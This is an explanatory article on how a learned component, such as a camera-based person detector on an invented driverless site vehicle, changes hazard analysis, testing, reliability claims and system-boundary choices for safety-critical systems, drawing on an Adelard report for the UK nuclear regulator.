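# Hazard Analysis of AI-Modulated Systems: How a Learned Component Changes the Safety Analysis of a Critical System

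## What an AI-modulated system is, and what conventional hazard analysis assumes

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, preferably before it is built. They use the results to choose safeguards, and they repeat the analysis when the system or its surroundings change. The practice has a long history in nuclear power and aviation, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes it as essential to developing both nuclear plants and passenger planes.

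The best-known hazard analysis methods were developed for systems whose engineers specified what each part had to do and then built the part to do it. In machine learning, developers instead give an algorithm a large set of examples, and the algorithm adjusts a model until the model's outputs fit the examples well enough. Nobody writes the rule that the finished model follows. Anyone who analyses a system containing such a model, or judges someone else's analysis, therefore needs to know what the older methods assume.

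### The system and its name

The term *AI-modulated system* comes from a report on nuclear safety, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (final version, 4 March 2026). Adelard, a British consultancy that works on the assurance of critical systems, wrote it for the UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The report's glossary defines an AI-modulated system as "a sociotechnical system containing AI or ML elements that shape or influence system behaviour". ML is machine learning, and *sociotechnical* means that the system includes people, organisations and rules as well as machinery.

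Adelard also counts the development process as part of the system, including collecting the training data and training the model. An analyst who leaves these activities out omits the closest thing the model has to a design, because they determine how it will behave. The *AI component* is only the trained model and the software that connects it to the rest of the system.

Adelard counts a system as AI-modulated even if it has no actuators and the AI only advises a person. For example, a tool that summarises plant data for a control-room operator influences what the operator does, and a summary that omits a critical reading can contribute to an accident.

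Many papers use "AI-enabled system" instead. Adelard avoids that phrase because it has positive connotations and presupposes that adding AI is beneficial. The objection is reasonable but modest, since papers that use the phrase can still examine AI critically. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) requires developers to justify the claim that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) also uses the phrase, and argues that existing risk evaluation neglects the interaction between people, technology and organisations. The wording matters more in a document that a regulator must judge, because the applicant may have to prove that the AI is beneficial.

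It is less certain whether Adelard coined the new term. In the 2026 report, Adelard explains only that it prefers "a more neutral term" and does not claim to have invented one. The earliest draft in the report's version history dates from April 2025. In the summary of a previous study for the regulator, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard wrote of "AI/ML systems", which suggests that it adopted the newer phrase between 2021 and April 2025. Searches found no earlier use in this sense, but this is weak evidence because web and literature searches match exact phrases poorly.

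The idea of an AI-modulated system is older than the name. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines "sociotechnical AI systems" as technical AI artefacts, human agents and institutions taken together, and it treats safety as an emergent property, meaning one that belongs to the combination and not to any single part. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of AI risks, uses "system" more narrowly, for one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or a content filter. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that this describes only a technical subsystem, because it leaves out the user and every other non-technical part. If an operator accepts a wrong answer because the previous hundred were right, only the wider definition includes the operator's misplaced trust in the analysis.

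Adelard defines the term broadly because it considers that an AI component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software, so any justification has to rest mainly on the system around it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026; AUC is a common accuracy score for classifiers) goes further, arguing that without a context of use, claims about the safety of a component are "merely technical artifice". But the same paper concedes that the boundary between a system and its environment is often hard to fix, and Adelard's "shape or influence" sets no threshold, so a plant whose engineers draft maintenance procedures with a chatbot arguably qualifies. The definition helps an analyst notice what an analysis would leave out by default, but it gives much less help in deciding how far the analysis should extend.

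### A driverless vehicle

The following example and its figures are invented. A driverless vehicle carries containers across an industrial site at 3 m/s, about the speed of a slow run. Twenty people work on the site, and the vehicle encounters a person on foot 20,000 times a year. That averages 1,000 encounters per worker a year, or about four each working day.

The vehicle has two devices that can stop it. One is a camera that feeds a learned detector, and the vehicle brakes when the detector reports a person. The other is a conventional laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever is in front and stops the vehicle for any object close ahead, whether a worker or a dropped pallet. A remote operator watches several vehicles at once.

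The AI component consists of the detector's trained model and its connecting software. The AI-modulated system also includes the scanner, the operator, the workers who cross the vehicle's path, and the people who chose and labelled the training images.

### The vocabulary of safety

In this example, the *harm* is a worker's broken leg. Safety engineers also count as harm damage to health that builds up slowly, such as damage from a toxic release.

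*Hazard* has more than one meaning. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), adopts the definition in the standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, "potential source of harm". By that definition, a loaded vehicle is a hazard simply because it is heavy and moves. Analysts of control systems usually want a narrower definition that covers only what a design can prevent, so they define a hazard as a system state that leads to harm in unfavourable conditions. For the vehicle, one such state is "moving towards a person who is nearer than the stopping distance". This state does not always lead to harm, because the person may jump aside. From here on, "hazard" has this narrower meaning. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

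A *failure* is behaviour that does not meet the requirements. If the scanner reports a clear path while a pallet lies just ahead, the scanner has failed. Failures and hazards often occur together, but either can occur alone. A worker who steps out from behind a container, inside the stopping distance, creates a hazard even though every device is working as intended. A scanner that stops the vehicle for a nonexistent object has failed without putting anyone in danger.

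That failure is harmless because the vehicle has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without threatening anyone. For this vehicle, the safe state is standing still with the brakes on. Adelard points out that the safe state depends on the application, and even for this vehicle it depends on location, since a vehicle parked across a fire exit is no longer safe in the ordinary sense.

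A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the vehicle, the main claim might be that it can carry containers on this site, at up to 3 m/s, without unacceptable risk to the people working there. A supporting claim might be that the scanner stops the vehicle in time, with the results of braking tests as evidence. The argument applies only to the stated use. If the owner moves the vehicle to a site with a steep ramp, the old braking tests no longer support it.

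UK law and regulation also require risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means that the owner must keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. If a cheap flashing light on the vehicle would prevent some collisions, the owner has to fit one, but the owner would probably not have to build a footbridge at every crossing point to remove a very small remaining risk. The risk that remains must also be tolerable.

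### Four established methods

Analysts choose a method according to how complex and critical the system is. IET describes methods ranging from simple lists based on experience to systematic techniques. In slides for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, which do not state its policy, Chambers (2025) treats several of the systematic techniques as the core methods to adapt for AI. Three of them appear below, followed by a more recent one.

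A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured meeting in which a team states what each part of a design should do, then applies guidewords such as "none", "too much", "too late" or "other than" to suggest deviations. For example, when the team applies "too late" to a vehicle's stop command, they ask what could delay the brakes and what would happen then.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the components. For each component, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the rest of the system, and the existing safeguards. A version called FMECA also ranks the failures by criticality.

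Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with an unwanted event at the top, such as "vehicle does not brake for a person", and works down through AND and OR gates to basic events. If the detector misses a person with probability *p* and the scanner misses the same person with probability *q*, an AND gate gives the probability of both misses as *pq*, provided the misses are independent. Heavy rain that degrades both devices would make the true probability higher than *pq*.

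In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, showing the commands and feedback between them. The analyst then asks when it would be dangerous to give, withhold or mistime each command. In the example, the remote operator might release the stopped vehicle after a worker has walked in front of it, because the video is a few seconds old and doesn't show the worker yet.

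### What the methods take for granted

A HAZOP team needs a statement of how the system is intended to work before it can identify deviations. FMEA needs a list of the ways each part can fail, and a fault tree needs a known path from those failures to the top event. STPA depends less on component failures, but the analyst still has to explain why a controller might issue a dangerous command. According to Adelard, many hazard identification techniques rely on knowing how individual components respond to their inputs and on finding all the ways they can fail.

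Engineers have that knowledge for *conventional systems*, whose behaviour they specified and can trace from requirement to implementation. Adelard states the assumptions behind the assurance of these systems, and the laser scanner easily meets each one.

Assurance of a conventional system aims to show that the system always meets its specification or fails safe. This presupposes complete requirements, meaning that the specification covers every input and every sequence of inputs. IET similarly describes traditional safety arguments as proofs that a system operates deterministically and safely across all its functions. For the scanner, an engineer can write the specification in a few lines. If any measured distance in the path ahead is shorter than a limit *D*, or if the readings stop arriving, the system must cut the drive and apply the brakes within a fixed time. Otherwise, it must not intervene.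 Every set of readings then has exactly one correct response. The requirement does not mention people, so the engineer does not have to define what a person looks like.

The limit *D* comes from elementary mechanics. A vehicle that travels at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a steady deceleration *a*, needs a stopping distance of

*s* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 3 m/s this comes to 3*t* + 4.5/*a* metres. The engineer measures *t* and *a* with the heaviest load on the site's most slippery surface, adds a margin, and sets *D* accordingly. Another engineer can repeat the calculation to check it.

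The design must also be visible. Adelard's premise is that a reader of the design documents can understand how each choice affects behaviour, and that reviewers can trace the behaviour back to what the designers intended. Engineers often draw this as a V. The left arm runs down from the overall requirements through the detailed ones to the implementation. The right arm runs back up through the tests, each of which checks the requirement at the same height on the left. In the scanner's software, a reviewer can find the comparison with *D*, trace it to the requirement that called for it, and find the test that exercises it.

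Visibility also explains why a limited number of tests can be convincing. Adelard notes that testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values because the behaviour between the boundaries is predictable. A tester puts an object just inside *D* and then just outside it. The software contains a single comparison, so the tester has no reason to expect an object at half the distance to get a different answer from the one just inside *D*.

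The analyst must also be able to identify the ways each component can fail. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design mistake produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions recur. Adelard's premise is that enough analysis and testing will find all such faults. Hardware also wears out or breaks, at rates that engineers can estimate from experience. The scanner has a laser, a receiver, a moving mirror, a processor and an output that cuts the drive. Each of these can fail in a handful of ways, and an FMEA of the whole device might fill a few pages. The designer can make most of these failures stop the vehicle, because a missing reading counts as a reason to stop.

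The last premise is that engineers can remove, or at least mitigate, a fault once they have found it. Suppose a programmer entered *D* in feet where the software expects metres. An engineer removes the fault by correcting the value, then repeats the tests that depend on it. The correction does not change how the scanner handles lost readings, and the reviewer can confirm this by inspection.

Regulators have built procedures on these premises. In the UK nuclear sector, the justification of a computer-based system has two legs. *Production excellence* means showing that the developers worked to a high standard from the first specification to the commissioned system. *Independent confidence-building measures* are a separate, thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose. Good practice counts toward the first leg because it is supposed to prevent faults and catch any that get in.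 The second leg benefits from a design that outsiders can examine.

Large conventional systems fall short of this ideal, and engineers knew that well before machine learning. IET warns that interaction between the parts of a complex system can produce accident sequences that a formal analysis did not identify. It also warns of hazards that arise without any fault, because the intended function was itself inadequate. The example vehicle can run into both problems without its detector contributing to either. Suppose a manager raises the speed to 4 m/s to clear a backlog. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it increases by 78 per cent, while *D* stays the same. The scanner still meets its specification, but it now stops the vehicle too late.

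*Unsafe at any AUC* takes from Leveson the lesson that bad decisions by individuals lead to accidents only when the structure of the system allows it. Here the structure allowed it because nothing tied the speed setting to *D*. An analyst who examined only the scanner, however thoroughly, would have missed this. The conventional premises nearly settle the analysis of the scanner itself, which leaves time to examine managers, speeds and backlogs. They don't do the same for the camera detector, because its behaviour comes from training images and its written requirement may be little more than "brake for people".

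## How a learned component breaks those assumptions

The scanner's requirement gives one correct response to every set of readings, but nobody can write the detector's requirement that way. "Brake for people" doesn't specify whether the vehicle should brake for someone sitting in a parked forklift, an arm visible around the edge of a container, or a life-size photograph on a safety poster. An engineer could add a clause for each case, but would first have to think of the case and then define words such as "arm" in pixels. Adelard's report for ONR points out that if engineers could define the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI.

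### Training images as the specification

The people who label the training images settle these questions instead. A labeller either draws a box around the arm or leaves it out, and training adjusts the model to reproduce that choice. Adelard concludes that the training data are the component's real specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe this as a change from deduction to induction. Engineers define conventional software deductively, by stating the output for each input or the rules the program must follow. In machine learning, developers choose a data set and a training objective (the score that training tries to improve), and those choices implicitly define the specification. Kroll and Berzins ask what a tester should verify the software against when no explicit specification exists.

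In practice, testers check the detector against additional labelled images. If the same labellers ignored people in forklifts in both the training and test images, the test will count a detector as correct when it ignores them too. Developers often split a single data set into training and test parts. Adelard accepts the result as evidence that the model fits the data, but warns that it cannot reveal a deficiency common to both parts. IET suggests separate teams for development and testing, which helps only if the test team collects and labels its own images.

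Training data also contain patterns that nobody meant to specify. In an example from Adelard, a model for finding anomalies in radiographs learns to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive cases. Similarly, if nearly every training image of a person on the container site shows an orange vest, the detector might depend on the vest. A reviewer could miss this error when reading the written requirement, because the requirement doesn't mention vests.

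Adelard proposes that developers justify their data by showing that the data are relevant to the application, trustworthy, and sufficient to cover the conditions of use. Sufficient coverage is hard to reconcile with realistic proportions. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying on the ground, a representative sample of 50,000 encounters contains about five such people, too few to learn from. Adding a thousand staged images of people lying down should improve the detector where a miss would be worst, but the data would then no longer match the site's proportions, and the average score on them would not estimate the site's miss rate. A separate test set with the right proportions would restore the estimate, but it would again contain very few people lying down.

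Simulated images are easy to produce in quantity, but their realism depends on the simulator. Real images from the site are the most representative but also the scarcest, especially for sensor faults and other abnormal conditions. Kroll and Berzins also point out the more basic problem that any data set is finite, while an open physical environment has an unbounded set of possible events. No number of images can therefore make the detector's specification as complete as the scanner's.

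### No step from intent to weights

A reviewer of the scanner's software can find the comparison with *D* and trace it to a requirement. A detector of useful size may have millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Adelard redraws the V-shaped lifecycle with a gap between the component's requirements and the trained model. Engineers can still derive the requirements, but no design document explains how the model meets them.

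Conventional methods can still check parts of the AI component. According to IET, conventional standards can cover a neural network's learning algorithm, and Adelard says conventional methods can also prove that the software running the model has no run-time errors. These checks show that the computer carries out the intended arithmetic, but they provide no evidence that the model can recognise people.

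Repair is also uncertain without the link between intent and weights. Suppose the developers discover that the detector misses people who carry ladders. They add images of ladders and retrain, which may change any of the weights. The new version may detect people with ladders but miss someone with an umbrella whom the old version detected. Adelard considers such side effects infeasible to predict for all but the simplest models, and notes that even the order of the training data can change the result. The developers therefore have to repeat the whole test after each repair, whereas the programmer who corrected *D* could repeat just a few cases.

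A learned component weakens both legs of the UK nuclear justification. Adelard doubts that good practice during production can keep faults out of a trained model or catch them later. Independent assessors can do little with the model except feed it inputs and look at the outputs.

### Systematic failures that look random

Once training has stopped, the detector gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so its failures are systematic, like those of conventional software. An engineer can describe the trigger of a conventional fault in a sentence, such as "whenever the limit is entered in feet", but nobody can describe the set of images that triggers a detector's failure. Adelard therefore recommends treating the detector's failures as stochastic, which means giving them a probability, as one would for a part that wears out.

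The probability that a detector misses a person depends on the site as well as the detector. Suppose a detector misses everyone who carries a large panel and nobody else. At a site where one encounter in 2,000 involves a panel, its miss rate is 1 in 2,000. If the owner moves the vehicle to a building site where one person in ten carries a panel, the miss rate rises to 1 in 10, although the detector's weights are unchanged. An engineer who treated the "1 in 2,000" on the data sheet as a fixed property, like the wear rate of a bearing, would underestimate the miss rate at the building site by a factor of 200.

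Misses also come in clusters. The detector may miss one worker with a panel at every crossing all morning. Successive camera frames of the same person differ very little, so ten frames do not give the detector ten separate chances. The fault tree's *pq* requires the detector's misses to be independent of the scanner's, but an analyst who cannot describe the images the detector gets wrong has no direct way to check this.

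### Untested cases between tested ones

Two well-chosen tests were enough for the scanner's comparison with *D*, but would not be enough for the detector. Adelard says an AI model's output is often a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", with errors far from the boundaries where a tester would look. The detector might find a worker at five metres and at six metres but miss the same worker at five and a half, because its weights need not represent distance as a single quantity that rises smoothly.

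If a tester cannot infer the results between the cases tested, only a test of every input would be conclusive. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with 256 levels, so there are more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible images. Most of them are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can list the rest. Each test also takes labour, because a person has to decide what the right answer is.

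These difficulties affect two claims that a safety case usually needs. One is that the analysts have found all the hazards. The vehicle's detector can be wrong in four ways: it can miss a person, report a person who isn't there, report too late or give the wrong position. An FMEA can list all four without identifying the conditions in which each occurs. The analyst does not know whether the misses are spread evenly or happen mostly on the night shift, at the one crossing where the scanner has the shortest view. When outputs are more open-ended, even the list of errors is incomplete. Adelard mentions language models that produce plausible but false text, and autonomous systems that reach their goal by a route nobody expected, sometimes without failing. A hazard analysis of such a system can be useful, but the team has no basis for calling it complete.

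The other claim is that the system will detect failures when they happen. When the scanner loses a reading, the system can detect that the reading is missing. When the detector misses a person, it outputs "no person", the same output it gives for an empty path. The system can tell the two apart only if another device detects the person by some other means. Many models produce a confidence score with each output, but Adelard sees little evidence that these scores match the probability of being correct, and advises against relying on them in operation.

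### How much testing a miss rate takes

If no analysis of the design can establish the miss rate, measurement is the obvious alternative. Suppose that the detector misses each person with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough encounters to make that probability no more than 5 per cent. For small *p* the condition comes to

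*n* ≈ 3/*p*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies this to the invented site, with its 20,000 encounters a year.

| Claimed miss rate | Encounters needed, with no miss | Time on the site | Misses per year at the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 8 weeks | 20 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 18 months | 2 |
| below 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 150 years | 0.02 |

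One miss during the test raises the first figure from 3,000 to about 4,700. If the developers retrain in response, the count restarts at zero for the new version.

The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent and representative. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list what this requires even for a rate of 1 in 1,000. The tester must draw cases at random from the real pattern of use, reproduce the real environment, judge every result correctly, and show that the future will resemble the past. The invented site would not meet these requirements, because all its encounters involve the same 20 workers. If misses depend mainly on who the person is, 3,000 encounters are closer to 20 tests. If the detector misses none of the 20 workers, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it has trouble with fewer than about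 14 per cent of such people, which is weak evidence about a new employee or a visitor.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. For a function needed no more than once a year, the probability of failure on demand must be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1, and each higher level divides that limit by ten. On this scale, 3,000 encounters without a miss would reach the SIL 3 limit of 1 in 1,000. But the vehicle needs its detector 20,000 times a year, and for functions needed that often the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures instead, to below 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁷ per hour at SIL 3.

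Running day and night, the vehicle has about 2.3 encounters an hour. If the detector were the only protection for people, it would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 230,000 encounters for SIL 1 and 1 in 23 million for SIL 3. Testing would take roughly 34 years to show this for SIL 1 and 3,400 years for SIL 3. Several vehicles could share the test if they all ran the same model in the same conditions, but a hundred of them would still need 34 years for SIL 3.

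The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since testing cannot show such failure rates for conventional software either. IET explains that a SIL also stands for a set of methods that engineers judge adequate for the risk, and developers of conventional software rely on those methods. IET thinks testing alone is unlikely to show that an AI system meets even the least demanding failure rates in current standards, and calls for other arguments, such as analytical ones.

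### Can anyone show an AI component's reliability?

Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, and that for all but the simplest applications the obstacles are effectively insurmountable with present technology. Adelard writes in one place that it is infeasible for an AI component to *achieve* the same reliability, and in another that the reliability *cannot be shown* to reach the expected level. These claims differ because a detector might miss only one person in 50 million without anyone being able to prove it. Adelard's arguments about requirements and testing support only the claim about proof. That is enough to keep a safety case from claiming this reliability, because a regulator has to decide on the evidence.

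Formal verification is the most direct reply, because it replaces sampling with proof. The user states a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a program tries to prove that every input in the range satisfies the condition, or else to find one that does not. A proof covers all the cases between two tests, which is exactly where testing is weakest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the annual contest between such programs. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, so guessing didn't pay. The problems included these:

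| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The craft stays stable within a given region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Outputs stay within limits over ranges of the inputs |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Small input changes have small effects; the estimate moves in the right direction; it stays within an expected range |
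| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |

The organisers use some of these problems to test the limits of the programs, so a network can be on the list without anyone having proved the property. The proposers of the transformer problem deliberately made their networks shallow and narrow, and the networks label only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

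In verification, the kind of property matters more than the size of the network. The collision-avoidance network receives five physical quantities, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can state a safety requirement in those terms and seek a proof over a whole range of flight conditions. Verifying such a network is an exception to Adelard's conclusion, and Adelard's reservation about the simplest applications allows for this. For image classifiers, the usual property concerns tiny changes to one chosen image. A proof would show that the detector still finds the worker in photograph 512 after a slight change in the pixels. It would not cover the same worker one step to the left, and it would assume that the label on the original photograph was correct.

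One problem in the competition comes closer to what the vehicle needs. It uses a generator trained to draw camera images of a vehicle ahead from a chosen distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings. The generator is joined to a network that estimates the distance from the image, and the combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. A verifier can then check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for every setting of the five numbers within a small range. This works around the lack of a pixel-level definition of an obstacle, but a proof would cover only images that the generator can draw, so someone would still have to show that real obstacles look like those images.

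Bayesian methods offer a different way out, by combining tests with earlier knowledge of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this works for airliners, whose critical failure rate must be about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing alone would take some 115,000 years, and after *n* hours without failure a tester with no other information can give only about even odds on the next *n*. Engineers escape this because they have examined the design and have grounds to believe that it contains no serious fault. Let *c* be their confidence in that belief before the test, and let *s* be the chance that a faulty system would pass an *n*-hour test. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, it survives a period eleven times as long with probability *s*¹¹. After the test, the chance of another 10*n* hours without failure is therefore

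(*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*¹¹) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*).

This is at least 0.96 when *c* is 0.95, whatever the value of *s*, but it can be as low as 0.16 when *c* is 0.1. A short test therefore provides much stronger evidence when the design review is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with a gradual introduction of the system. If the first year of service totals 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and the record from that year then supports the next one.

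The method sets no limit on the size of a network, because it uses only the test record and the value of *c*. But *c* has to come from an understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby, in the June 2025 revision of their report, judge infeasible for machine learning. They also describe proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative. Adelard's assessment, the most recent of these, reaches the same position nine months later. For a detector known to miss some people, *c* is zero, and the formula reduces to *s*¹⁰, which can be close to zero.

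The most optimistic figures come from a proposal to combine several unreliable components. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, consider a driverless freight train that must not miss an obstacle more than 10⁻⁷ times an hour, a target they associate with SIL 3. From published reports they infer that neither a neural network nor conventional image processing then had a misclassification probability below 0.02. They assume 0.04 for each and put one of each into a module that reports an obstacle if either part does. If the two err independently, the module misses 0.04², or 0.0016, of obstacles. With two obstacles a day this is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses an hour, far too many. They then install three such modules and brake the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. The result is

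(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

nearly 300 times better than the target. The calculation works for a network of any size, since it uses only error rates.

The safety argument depends on the six parts erring independently. If all six missed one obstacle in 1,000, such as a dark object at dusk, the train would miss obstacles about 8 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, about 800 times the target. Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing for independence by comparing which pixels each part relied on. This is useful evidence, but two parts can rely on different pixels and still miss the same object. Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults, not against a trained model's errors.

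To meet the target, fewer than about one in 830,000 obstacles can be missed by all six parts. By the rule used earlier, showing this directly would take about 2.5 million representative obstacles without a joint miss. Gleirscher and colleagues instead suggest dividing the images that the network classifies as obstacles into connected groups and drawing examples until every group has appeared. But a kind of obstacle that the network misses still has to be drawn before anyone can notice it. If it makes up a fraction *u* of the images, then by the same rule it takes about 3/*u* draws to have 95 per cent confidence of drawing it at least once.

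## Drawing the system boundary and modelling what lies inside it

Neither testing nor proof can show that the detector misses people rarely enough, so most of the safety argument has to depend on the equipment, people and procedures around it. The analyst must first decide which of these to include. Adelard regards this as normal preparation for a hazard analysis and supplies a starting list of parts, which it calls an *ecosystem model*.

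### The ecosystem model

Some parts of the system model belong to the design of the AI and others to its operation. The trained model, its connecting software and the monitors belong to both, because designers build them and the site runs them. The system also includes the organisations that supply models and computing power, and the people who decide whether to accept the system into service. Regulation, ethical frameworks and the public lie outside the system but influence it. The table applies the system model to the driverless vehicle, using invented details like the rest of the example.

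| Group | Part | On the example site | How it could contribute to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Training data | Labelled images of workers and empty paths | The images predate the workers' new grey jackets |
| Design | Model design | The developers' choice of image resolution | A distant person covers too few pixels |
| Design | Task and role analysis | A study of the remote operator's work | The study assumes that only one vehicle stops at a time |
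| Design and operation | AI component | The detector's model and connecting software | The software drops images when the processor is busy |
| Design and operation | Monitors | A check on image brightness | A bright image passes the check despite mud on the lens |
| Operation | Sensors | The camera and the laser scanner | A knock tilts the bracket that holds both |
| Operation | Data sources | A site map with speed limits | The map omits a new crossing |
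| Operation | Operators and their interfaces | The remote operator and the video screen | The video is a few seconds old |
| Operation | Actuators | The drive and the brakes | Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance |
| Operation | People affected | Workers and visitors | Workers learn that the vehicle stops, and cross closer to it |
| Supply | AI providers | The company that sold the original model | An update changes the model without notice |
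| Assurance | Acceptance roles and safety case | The manager who approves the vehicle | The manager relies on test results from another site |
| Outside influences | Regulation and policy | The regulator's guidance | The guidance covers scanners but not learned detectors |

Adelard wants the decision to accept a system to depend on requirements for the whole system as well as an evaluation of the AI. A site that bought the vehicle because its detector scored well would have checked only one row of the table.

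Adelard does not claim that the list is complete. The list has no separate entry for maintenance staff, or for managers who change how a site uses the system after accepting it. An analyst who relied on the list alone could easily overlook the manager who raised the vehicle's speed to 4 m/s. Adelard also leaves the relationships between the parts to the analyst, because they differ between systems. Most of the hazards in the table depend on such a relationship. Worn brakes, for instance, are dangerous because an engineer calculated the scanner's limit *D* from measurements on newer brakes.

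### A narrow boundary and a wide one

The analyst could include only the technology, meaning the camera, detector, scanner, drive and brakes. This has practical advantages because the supplier has the drawings and engineers can test each connection. Adelard mentions a technology-only boundary as one option but calls it limited. A sociotechnical boundary would add the operator, the workers, the developers and the managers.

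The difference matters when, for example, the operator releases a stopped vehicle and it hits a worker. Within the narrow boundary, the release is an external input, and the vehicle responded to it correctly. An analyst using the wider boundary would also ask why the operator thought the path was clear, and would find that the video was delayed.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* bases its case for analysing hazards at system level on a lesson from Leveson: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." If a fence kept everyone off the vehicle's route, it would injure nobody even if its detector missed half of all people. But workers could come to trust a detector that never missed anyone so much that they stepped out too close for the vehicle to stop.

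The same chapter gives an example from policing. Developers can adjust a model that predicts crime until its outputs pass a fairness test. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and developers may then use the arrest records to train the next version. The bias returns through the data, even though the earlier model passed its test. An analyst can see this loop only if the boundary includes the places the data come from and the officers who use the predictions.

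*From Silos to Systems* limits the system to the parts over which designers, developers, engineers or automated agents have some influence. In its example, a company repairing a roof can put up a fence on that roof but not on the house next door. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* similarly recommends including the accident-related conditions that designers can partly control. Drawing the boundary this way lets the analyst turn a hazard inside it into a requirement that somebody can meet.

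Different organisations applying this criterion will draw different boundaries. The detector's supplier controls how the images are labelled, and the site owner controls the layout of the crossings. If each analyses only what it controls, neither will notice the hazard created when the labellers have ignored people behind railings and the owner puts railings at every crossing.

"Some control" can also be read broadly or narrowly. The owner can't dictate where every worker walks, but can move the canteen door that sends them across the vehicle's route. An owner who wanted a short analysis could claim to control very little. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, developers rarely control every condition that leads to an accident, so the analysis must also cover governance, including the institutions that assign responsibility for the other conditions. Meanwhile, the analyst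 can record an uncontrolled condition as an assumption, such as "the model's supplier gives a month's notice of any change". An assumption is weaker than a safeguard because nobody on the site can enforce it, but someone can check whether it still holds.

### What a wide boundary costs

A wider boundary means more work, and the number of possible relationships grows faster than the number of parts, since *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A boundary around the trained model, its connecting software, the monitors, the sensors and the actuators contains five parts, which form ten pairs. Adelard's full list has 33 different parts, which form 528 pairs. Most of those pairs will have no important connection, but analysts still have to check them.

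*From Silos to Systems* applied STPA to three AI systems and the processes that produced them, and its case studies give some idea of the effort involved. For a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, the lead author held one preliminary meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and otherwise relied mainly on a published paper. For an algorithm that sets insulin doses, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The study of image generators used for storyboards took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

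The researchers chose these systems partly because they could work closely with the development teams. A site owner who buys a detector from a large company may not get even one meeting with its developers. The wide boundary would then contain parts that the analyst cannot change or examine, and including them in a diagram would add no information to the analysis.

Adelard expects the scoping stage to produce a range of boundaries and viewpoints for later work to draw on, rather than a single boundary. For the vehicle, the analyst could examine the path from camera to brakes component by component, and cover purchasing, staffing and site management in less detail. The coarser analysis would still show where the detailed one depends on people outside its boundary.

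### Models of the same system

Once the analyst has chosen what to include, Adelard recommends modelling it from several perspectives, because each model captures different aspects of the system. The example vehicle makes these differences fairly clear, although Adelard does not state what each model shows that the others miss.

An *architecture model* shows the physical and software components and their connections. It is especially useful for finding parts that supposedly separate devices share, which the operator's job description would not show. For example, if the camera and the scanner draw power from the same cable, a break in it disables both, and the fault tree's *pq* no longer applies.

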